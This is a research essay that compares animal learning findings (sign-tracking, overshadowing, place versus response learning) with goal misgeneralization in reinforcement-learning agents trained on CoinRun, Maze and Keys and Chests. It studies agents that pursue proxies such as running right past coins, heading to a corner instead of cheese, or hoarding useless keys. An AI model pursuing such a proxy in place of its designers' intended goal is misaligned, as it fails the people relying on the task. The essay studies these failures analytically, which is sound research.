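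*Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* raises a further objection. In training, people had to select the rewarded colour to earn the money, so the later effect could come from repeated selection and not from the colour's value. *Distractors associated with reward break through the focus of attention* describes how Le Pelley and colleagues avoided this problem. In their task, a coloured shape showed how much a correct answer was worth but was never the target, so any pull towards it could not come from practice at selecting it.

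The effect can also fade. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), Anderson, Laurent and Yantis used distractors that already stood out visually. A history of high reward made them more distracting, but the added effect disappeared over several hundred unrewarded trials. Repeatedly seeing the colour without the money may weaken the effect more than a few days away from the task would. *Visual attention* (2026), a review, still lists the role of learned value as a topic of debate.

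### How approach can win although it costs reward

Standard models of reward learning have difficulty explaining why a pigeon pecks when pecking cancels its food. In these models, an animal learns how much reward each action brings and comes to prefer the better one, so the pigeon should stop pecking. Dayan and colleagues proposed that a second influence competes with these learned action values.

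In their model, the bird can peck the lit key or withhold. Withholding brings one unit of food and pecking brings none. The bird learns three numbers:

- $q_N$, the average reward after withholding
- $q_G$, the average reward after pecking
- $v$, the average reward after the light comes on, whatever the bird does.

After each trial, the bird moves $v$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the reward $r$ it received, so that $v$ becomes $v + \eta(r - v)$. It updates either $q_N$ or $q_G$ in the same way, depending on which action it took.

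An ordinary learner would compare $q_N - v$ with $q_G - v$, or how much better each action is than average. Dayan and colleagues add a bonus for pecking that grows with $v$, because pigeons tend to approach and peck things that predict food. A weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 sets how much this tendency counts against the learned action values:

$$\text{withhold: } (1-\omega)(q_N - v)$$

$$\text{peck: } (1-\omega)(q_G - v) + \omega v$$

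The probability of withholding depends on the difference between the two:

$$P(\text{withhold}) = \sigma\big(\mu\,[(1-\omega)(q_N - q_G) - \omega v]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function from the logistic regressions, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the bird favours the higher number.

Suppose a bird with $\omega = 0.8$ and $\mu = 5$ has learned the rule perfectly, so $q_N = 1$ and $q_G = 0$, and gets food on 38 percent of trials, so $v = 0.38$. Withholding scores 0.2 × (1 − 0.38) = 0.124, and pecking scores 0.2 × (0 − 0.38) + 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.228. Pecking scores higher, so the bird withholds on only about 37 percent of trials, even though its learned value for pecking is zero. Without the bonus ($\omega = 0$), it would withhold on more than 99 percent of trials.

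The result is also stable, because if the bird withheld more often, it would get more food, the light would become more valuable and the urge to peck would grow. Pecking more often would lower the light's value and weaken the urge. This may be why cancelling the food reduces pecking without ending it. At $\omega = 2/3$ the bird settles at pecking exactly half the time, whatever the value of $\mu$.

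Dayan and colleagues also simulated a maze with food in one place and a light that had previously signalled food in another. The simulated animal went to the food when $\omega$ was small, but went to the light first from almost anywhere in the maze when $\omega$ was large. At intermediate values, the outcome depended on where it started.

Both influences in the model favour food, so the model doesn't assume that the animal has conflicting goals. But one influence can act only through a few built-in responses, mainly approach. The researchers assigned the bonus to pecking, reasoning that animals evolved to approach because it usually works. If the bird's built-in response to the light were holding still instead of pecking, the same bonus would help it learn the rule faster.

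The researchers chose $\omega$ by hand, so the model shows that such a competition could produce the behaviour, but not how strong the pull is in real animals. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014) tests a related idea against data. Its model also combines two learning systems, and it reproduces the results Flagel and colleagues obtained with flupenthixol.

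### Five criteria

Some of the behavior in this research is not cue capture in the full sense, because the animal or person loses little or nothing by it. A rat may gnaw the lever and then collect its pellet, and a person may take only 16 milliseconds longer to find a shape.

It is also hard to show where the pull comes from. One common test makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, and checks whether the animal still responds. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* (2015) reports that sign-tracking persists after this treatment, though *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* (2019) notes that later work disputes such findings. Even if the result holds, it doesn't rule out an ordinary habit, which can also persist after its reward loses value. A better test is to cancel the food whenever the animal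 approaches the cue, because a habit needs a history of reward and this approach is never rewarded.

A strict definition of cue capture therefore has five criteria:

1. There is a cue that predicts reward and has a location. A tone that seems to come from nowhere in particular can excite an animal, but gives it nothing to approach.
2. The behaviour goes to the cue itself. This is only clear when the cue and the reward are in different places, as in the long box.
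3. Responding to the cue costs reward or gets in the way of what the animal or person is trying to do.
4. The pull comes from the cue's learned value, not from having learned that the action brings reward. An animal that approaches a light because approaching it used to pay is following an instrumental habit.
5. The behaviour continues after the animal has experienced the cost and had a chance to learn from it. One wasted trip to the light could be a mistake, but the pigeons that Williams and Williams switched to the cancelling rule went on pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

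## Whether cue capture describes the agents

The researchers who trained and studied the CoinRun and Maze agents call this behavior goal misgeneralization. They don't use the term cue capture, so each agent has to be tested separately against the five criteria for it.

It isn't obvious which thing in the game is the cue and which is the reward. For a rat, the lever is the cue and the pellet is the reward. In CoinRun, the reward is a number that only the training algorithm receives. The agent receives images, and the coin and the end wall regularly appeared in them just before the number arrived. If the coin is the food and the wall is the lever, the agent resembles a rat that runs past its food to gnaw the lever. If both are levers, the agent runs past the more conspicuous one. In the table, both count as cues because the network never receives the reward.

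| Criterion | CoinRun actor | CoinRun critic | One-square maze agent | 5 × 5 maze agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A predictive cue with a location | Yes: the coin and the end wall | Yes: the end wall | Yes for the cheese; doubtful for the corner, which nothing marks except the walls | Same as the one-square agent |
| 2. Behaviour goes to the cue | No: it passes most coins and runs through the wall | Not applicable: it chooses no actions | It goes to the corner, but perhaps not to any cue there | Often goes to the cheese, but the reward is there too |
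| 3. This costs reward | Yes, when it passes a coin it could reach | Not directly: the error is in an estimate | Yes | Only when it goes to the corner |
| 4. The pull comes from the cue's learned value | Unlikely: it leaves the spot the critic values most | It values the wall, but this exerts no pull | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5. It continues after experience of the cost | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

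None of the four meets all five criteria. The CoinRun actor fails the second outright, while most of the other gaps are missing evidence.

### Agents that pass the conspicuous thing

Sign-tracking animals go to something small and conspicuous that stays in one spot. The coin and the cheese fit that description, and touching them was the only way to earn reward in training. Yet the CoinRun actor and the one-square maze agent mostly head in a direction or to a place instead, which is odd if cue capture explains their behavior. Rats that learned to expect food after a clicker sounded didn't approach the clicker, presumably because the sound gave them no clear target, and "right" is even less of a target.

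The CoinRun agent also loses less reward by running right than it seems. The image shows only the character's surroundings, so an agent looking for a coin would run right too until one came into view. The CoinRun agent loses reward only when it passes a coin that it could see and reach. This doesn't apply to the one-square agent in Maze, where the image shows the whole level.

### A value that exerts no pull

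The fourth criterion is hard for any agent trained with PPO to meet. Suppose a light comes on somewhere in a maze and the agent gets 10 points 20 steps later, whatever it does. Pigeons peck the light and some rats gnaw the lever in roughly this arrangement.

The critic would learn to raise its estimate when the light comes on. But PPO makes an action more likely only if what followed was better than the critic's estimate. Walking to the light and walking away from it both lead to 10 points, so on average neither would beat the estimate. The actor should therefore learn no preference for the light, however much the light raises the critic's estimate.

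In the model by Dayan and colleagues, a pigeon pecks because a built-in tendency to approach adds a bonus that grows with the light's value. PPO has no such bonus. An agent could still approach a light because approaching similar things had led to reward before, but that would be an ordinary learned habit, which the fourth criterion excludes.

This is an argument from the training rule, not an experimental result. Neural networks generalise in unexpected ways, and chance could favour approach in some runs. But the argument fits what happens at the permeable wall in CoinRun, where the critic has learned a high value for a cue and the actor still leaves the position that the critic rates highest.

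### Agents that paid the cost while they were still learning

Pigeons kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials after pecking began to cancel their food. The CoinRun and Maze agents had no comparable chance to learn, because their networks didn't change during the test, so even 1,000 trips to the empty corner by the Maze mouse would not count as persistence.

The closest evidence comes from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who placed the cheese outside the corner in some of the training mazes. With ordinary training, the agents kept going to the corner unless these mazes made up about 10 percent of the total. Even at 1 percent, an agent encountered mazes throughout training where the corner gave no reward, so it had the chance to learn from them.

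Going to the corner rarely lost the agents any reward in training, though they do appear to have persisted despite those losses. A pigeon under the cancelling rule loses its food on every trial in which it pecks. The corresponding training would put the cheese away from the corner in nearly every maze. The researchers included such runs as a baseline, and these agents learned to go for the cheese. So did agents under regret-based training when only 1 percent of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner, since that method presents those mazes more often. The corner habit seems to survive because it seldom loses the agent any reward, which is a simpler explanation than capture.

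Agents can also keep an old preference through later training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained maze agents to reach one coloured shape for 3 million steps, then a different one for another 3 million. Reward often dropped at the switch and recovered quickly. Afterwards, the agents still favoured the colour and shape of their first goal. In these runs, however, the second set of mazes contained only the new goal, so the old preference could persist without reducing the agent's reward. This result therefore doesn't meet the fifth criterion either.

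A direct test would be to continue training the finished CoinRun agent on levels where the coin is never at the end. If cue capture describes the agent, it should keep running past coins long after a new agent trained on the same levels would have learned to collect them. The comparison is needed because any trained network takes some time to change.

### The best case for the label

Of the four, the CoinRun critic best supports the label. The end wall is visible, has a location and regularly came with reward. The critic values it even when there is no coin. Langosco and colleagues mention "a tall, left-facing wall" as something the agent might be navigating towards. If the actor had stopped at the permeable wall or turned back to it, cue capture would reasonably describe the whole agent.

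The 5 × 5 maze agent gives a different reason to call the behaviour cue capture. It goes to the cheese more often when the cheese is fewer steps away, and perhaps also when the cheese only looks close. Mini and colleagues call this pursuit "perceptually activated", which sounds much like cue capture. Editing a single activation in the network can also make the mouse go to an empty square and ignore the real cheese.

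But the reward is at the cheese, so a mouse that goes to nearby cheese is doing what its designers wanted. The third criterion therefore fails in exactly the cases where the cheese attracts the mouse most. The artificial activation does make the mouse lose reward, but the simplest explanation is that it changes where the network represents the cheese as being. In that case, the mouse would be acting on wrong information about the cheese's location rather than being captured by a cue.

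The agents that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained with cheese on a dish come closer to cue capture. The dish was an object with a location, and it usually came with reward. When the cheese was elsewhere, many agents went to the dish, which ended the episode without reward. The first three criteria are met, at least for the agents that received several copies of the dish's position. The fourth isn't met, because moving towards the dish had nearly always led to reward in training.

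### Keys and Chests

The closest case to cue capture comes from Keys and Chests, a game in which the agent was rewarded only for opening chests but also gathered keys it didn't need. Langosco and colleagues built the game by modifying Procgen's Heist, based on a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. They describe the agent's strategy as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

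Abdel Sadek and colleagues got a similar result in their own version, where the agent receives grids of object positions instead of a picture. Their training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so 7 of the 10 keys were useless. Agents given ordinary training collected too many keys until about 10 percent of the training levels also had 10 keys and 3 chests. The tendency therefore doesn't depend on how a key looks on the screen.

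Collecting surplus keys usually reduces the agent's return only slightly. If a useless key delays opening a chest by 50 steps, the discounted reward for the chest is still $0.999^{50}$, or about 95 percent, of what it would have been. The agent lost more reward when it chased the key icons in its inventory display, at the top right of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

This behavior resembles sign-tracking more than anything the CoinRun or Maze agents do. The key icons are conspicuous and have a location, and the agent gives up reward to head for the icons themselves. The behavior also resembles that of the animals that learned to exchange an object for food and then had trouble letting go of it, because an agent that already holds the keys needs only to walk to a chest.

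The icons probably attract the agent because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so it detects a key in the display much as it detects one in the maze. The display may have caused less trouble in training because keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so the agent rarely held many keys at once, whereas unused keys pile up in the test.

If that is right, the agent is misclassifying the icons as keys it can collect. A rat at the lever isn't making this kind of mistake, because it goes to the food cup as soon as the lever retracts. The fourth criterion therefore remains doubtful. Approaching real keys led to reward in training, and the agent may just be doing the same with pictures of keys. The fifth criterion is untested, as it is for the other agents. An agent without memory also can't detect that it has spent 200 steps trying to reach the same icon.

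Langosco and colleagues say this happened "occasionally" but don't report a frequency. The interpretation could easily be checked by moving the display to another corner. If the agent follows the display, the icons attract it, but if it still gets stuck at the top right, the icons may have had little to do with it.

### Rats that learn a place and rats that learn a turn

Psychologists have long argued about a similar question in rats. A rat that has learned to find food in a maze might have learned where the food is or which way to turn. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews the history of this dispute.

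In the 1940s, Edward Tolman and colleagues listed three things that a rat could learn:

- to follow paths with certain visible features
- to turn right at the junction
- to go to a particular place, such as the spot under the window.

Tolman's group dismissed the first because earlier work suggested that rats found it hard to use cues inside a maze. To compare the other two, they used a plus-shaped maze and started the rats sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. For some rats, the food stayed in one arm. For others, it moved so that the same turn always led to it. The rats whose food stayed in one arm learned much faster, and the group concluded that learning a place is simpler than learning a turn.

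Later experiments didn't always agree. In a different version, every rat starts from one arm and the food is always in another, so the rat can succeed by learning either the place or the response (which way to turn). An agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level is in the same position. The researchers then start the rat from the opposite arm. Suppose it learned to go from the north arm to food in the west arm, which is a right turn. Starting from the south, a rat that learned the place turns left and goes west again, while a rat that learned the response turns right and ends up in the east arm.

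Packard and McGaugh ran this test in 1996, on the eighth and sixteenth days. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes how untreated rats shifted from the place to the response as training went on. Goodman concludes that either kind of learning can dominate, depending on the amount of training, what the animal can see around it, its emotional arousal and other conditions.

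The CoinRun actor behaves like a rat that has learned a response, such as a turn. It keeps moving right when the coin is elsewhere, and even through the wall. The comparison is loose, since a rat's turn is relative to its body and the agent's "right" is relative to the screen. The agent has also learned far more than one repeated movement, because it has to jump over saws and chasms on the way, but its habit of moving right determines where it ends up.

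The one-square maze agent looks more like a place learner. An agent that just preferred going up and right would get stuck in dead ends in many mazes, because the only route to the corner may first lead down or left. The trained agent must at least use the walls to choose its route. Results from mazes with long detours would be the most informative, but Langosco and colleagues don't report them separately.

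The 5 × 5 agent seems to use both a visible feature, Tolman's first possibility, and a place. "Place" is too definite a word, though. In mazes without inner walls, the mouse didn't consistently head for the corner from the middle, and it's unclear from the direction channels whether the network represents a corner at all.

The CoinRun agent may learn a response and the Maze agent a place because the two games show them different views. CoinRun's camera stays centred on the character and shows no fixed landmarks until the end of the level, while Maze's fixed camera shows the whole layout. This explanation would fit Goodman's list of conditions, but no one has tested it by training the same agent on both games with the cameras swapped.

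The labels mean less for agents than for rats. In rats, place learning depends mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum, so the distinction is partly anatomical. Each agent has one shared network, so the terms describe only its behaviour. Clark Hull, Tolman's main opponent, advised psychologists to think of an animal as "a completely self-maintaining robot" so that they wouldn't read human thoughts into it, and this advice seems even more apt for software.

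### Overshadowing

Place and response learning describe what an agent has learned, but don't explain why the coin or cheese has so little influence. Overshadowing may help explain this. It occurs when two cues appear together before a reward and the learner associates the reward mostly with the more noticeable one.

The standard account is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, from 1972. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, explain its terms. After each trial, the associative strength $V_X$ of a cue $X$ changes by

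$$\Delta V_X = \alpha_X\,\beta\,\Big(\lambda - \sum V\Big)$$

Here $\alpha_X$ is the cue's salience, or how readily it attracts attention. The learning rate $\beta$ depends on the reward, $\lambda$ is the strength that the reward can support, and $\sum V$ is the combined strength of all the cues present. The bracket is the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected from all the cues together. *How common is a common error term?* calls this difference a "common error term". Because the cues share it, one cue's gain leaves less for the others to gain.

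Suppose place has a salience of 0.4, the object has a salience of 0.1, the reward is 10 and $\beta$ is 1. Both cues start at zero and always appear together.

| Trial | Error before the update | Strength of place | Strength of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 1.875 |
| Many | 0 | 8 | 2 |

Place always gains four times as much as the object, and learning stops when the two add up to 10, so they end at 8 and 2. Either cue alone would eventually have reached 10, though the object would have done so slowly. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, rules of this type predict that each cue weakens the other, but the less salient one loses more.

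When the cheese moves, the corner has a strength of 8 and the cheese has 2, so the agent should favour the corner. The rule also predicts that the object keeps a little influence, which fits CoinRun quite well. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When the coin's position varies in training, place predicts reward less well, and agents learn to collect the coin. Similarly, an overshadowed cue should become strong if it is trained by itself.

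The saliences of 0.4 and 0.1 are only an illustration, but some evidence suggests that place is the easier cue to learn. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021) trained agents on two-dimensional tasks in which the relevant property could be position, colour, shape or texture. Without extra help, the agents fully solved only the tasks that depended on position. They partly learned colour and did badly on shape and texture. In these tasks, position was a property of objects, not a destination, so the result supports the assumption only indirectly.

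Salience also varies between networks. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* found that shape usually mattered more than colour to its maze agents, the opposite order. Its model of how their preferences develop resembles the Rescorla–Wagner rule and, like it, predicts overshadowing. With saliences fitted to 298 agents and starting values of zero, the model predicts that training on a black cross would put about 87 percent of the resulting value on the cross shape and 13 percent on black. Black was also the colour of the walls, so it did little to distinguish the goal.

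The agents in that study also showed something like *blocking*, in which an animal learns little about a new cue because an old one already predicts the reward. An agent trained first on another red shape and then on a red cross valued red more, but valued the cross shape much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross. A CoinRun agent that finds out early that moving right leads to reward might learn little about the coin for the same reason. If place already had a strength of 10, the error would be zero and the object would gain nothing. But the order of training explained only a small part of the overall preferences of the agents in the study, and a version of the model that ignored order fitted almost as well.

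### Where PPO departs from the rule

The critic is the part of the agent that the Rescorla–Wagner rule describes best. Imagine a very simple critic that adds up features of the image, $\hat{V} = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. Correcting it towards a reward $r$ changes the contribution of each feature by

$$\Delta (w_i x_i) = \eta\, x_i^2\,(r - \hat{V})$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is the same rule, with $x_i^2$ as the salience. A place feature twice as strong as the object feature would produce exactly the split of 8 to 2. The real critic has many layers, and the features themselves change during training. Sosa and Treviño stress that salience in animals changes with experience as well, so fixed saliences are a simplification in both cases.

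The actor departs much further from the rule because it learns only from the results of its own actions. A rat in a Pavlovian experiment gets its pellet no matter what it does, so a completely unexpected reward produces the largest change. But an agent that never reaches the coin gets no reward to learn from.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* captures this difference in its own update rule. If $v$ is the total value that the agent places on a goal, the speed of learning is proportional to

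$$(1-\tau v)\,\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)$$

The first bracket is an error term like the one in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and $\tau$ sets where learning stops. The rest of the expression, which that rule lacks, is largest when the agent is undecided and small when the agent almost always or almost never goes for the goal. With the fitted value $\tau = 0.698$, an agent with $v = -4$ learns only about a quarter as fast as an undecided agent with $v = 0$, even though its error is much larger.

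Even this version models only preferences between objects, and it was fitted to agents with one random seed each. Its predicted values explain about two thirds of the variation in the agents' measured scores. The model has no term for place because the goals appeared at random squares, so it can't be used to predict whether a corner would overshadow the cheese.

If strengths of 8 and 2 described the whole CoinRun agent, the actor would stay at the place that the critic values. It doesn't, so the actor and the critic need separate sets of strengths, and for the actor the winning "cue" may not be a cue at all. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* notes that Rescorla and Wagner's theory was later extended to learning from the results of actions. But the rule doesn't explain how an agent finds its way through a maze, or why the cheese matters less when it is farther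 away.

### Habit and goal misgeneralization

"Habit" fits all of these agents, so it isn't very informative. In Hull's theory, a habit is a link from a stimulus to a response that becomes automatic with repetition. *The Memory System Engaged During Acquisition Determines the Effectiveness of Different Extinction Protocols* treats response learning in the plus maze as a habit in this sense, so the word suits the CoinRun actor best.

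The usual test for a habit is to make the reward worthless and check whether the animal continues the behavior. After training, an agent would always continue, because the reward isn't part of its input and its network no longer changes. Even an agent that collected every coin would therefore count as habitual by this test.

Goal misgeneralization is defined by comparing behaviour with what the designer wanted, so it is compatible with any of the other descriptions. Langosco and colleagues divide it into kinds. They call the CoinRun actor's behaviour a *directional proxy*, and the one-square agent's and the CoinRun critic's a *location proxy*. Collecting keys is an *instrumental goal*, something useful only as a means to the real one. The first two kinds correspond closely to response learning and place learning, although the researchers arrived at them without drawing on the rat experiments.

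### Which description fits which agent

| Agent | Description that fits best | How well cue capture fits |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun actor | Response learning: it moves right and avoids hazards | Badly: it passes the coin and runs through the wall |
| CoinRun critic | Overshadowing: the end of the level has taken the value that the coin should have | In part: it values a cue but chooses no actions |
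| One-square maze agent | Place learning, judged by behaviour alone | Unproven: no one has identified a cue at the corner |
| 5 × 5 maze agent | A mixture of seeking the cheese and going to the corner, depending on distance | Badly for the cheese, which pays; unproven for the corner |
| Keys and Chests agent | An instrumental goal pursued too far | Best of the five, but only when it chases the key icons |

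The entry for the one-square maze agent is the least certain. Nearly everything known about how maze networks work internally comes from the 5 × 5 agent, and the two agents may go to the corner for different reasons. If the one-square agent follows a visible feature of the corner, such as the point where the top and right borders meet, a copy of that feature elsewhere in the maze should attract it. That would meet the first three criteria, and cue capture would be worth reconsidering for this agent.
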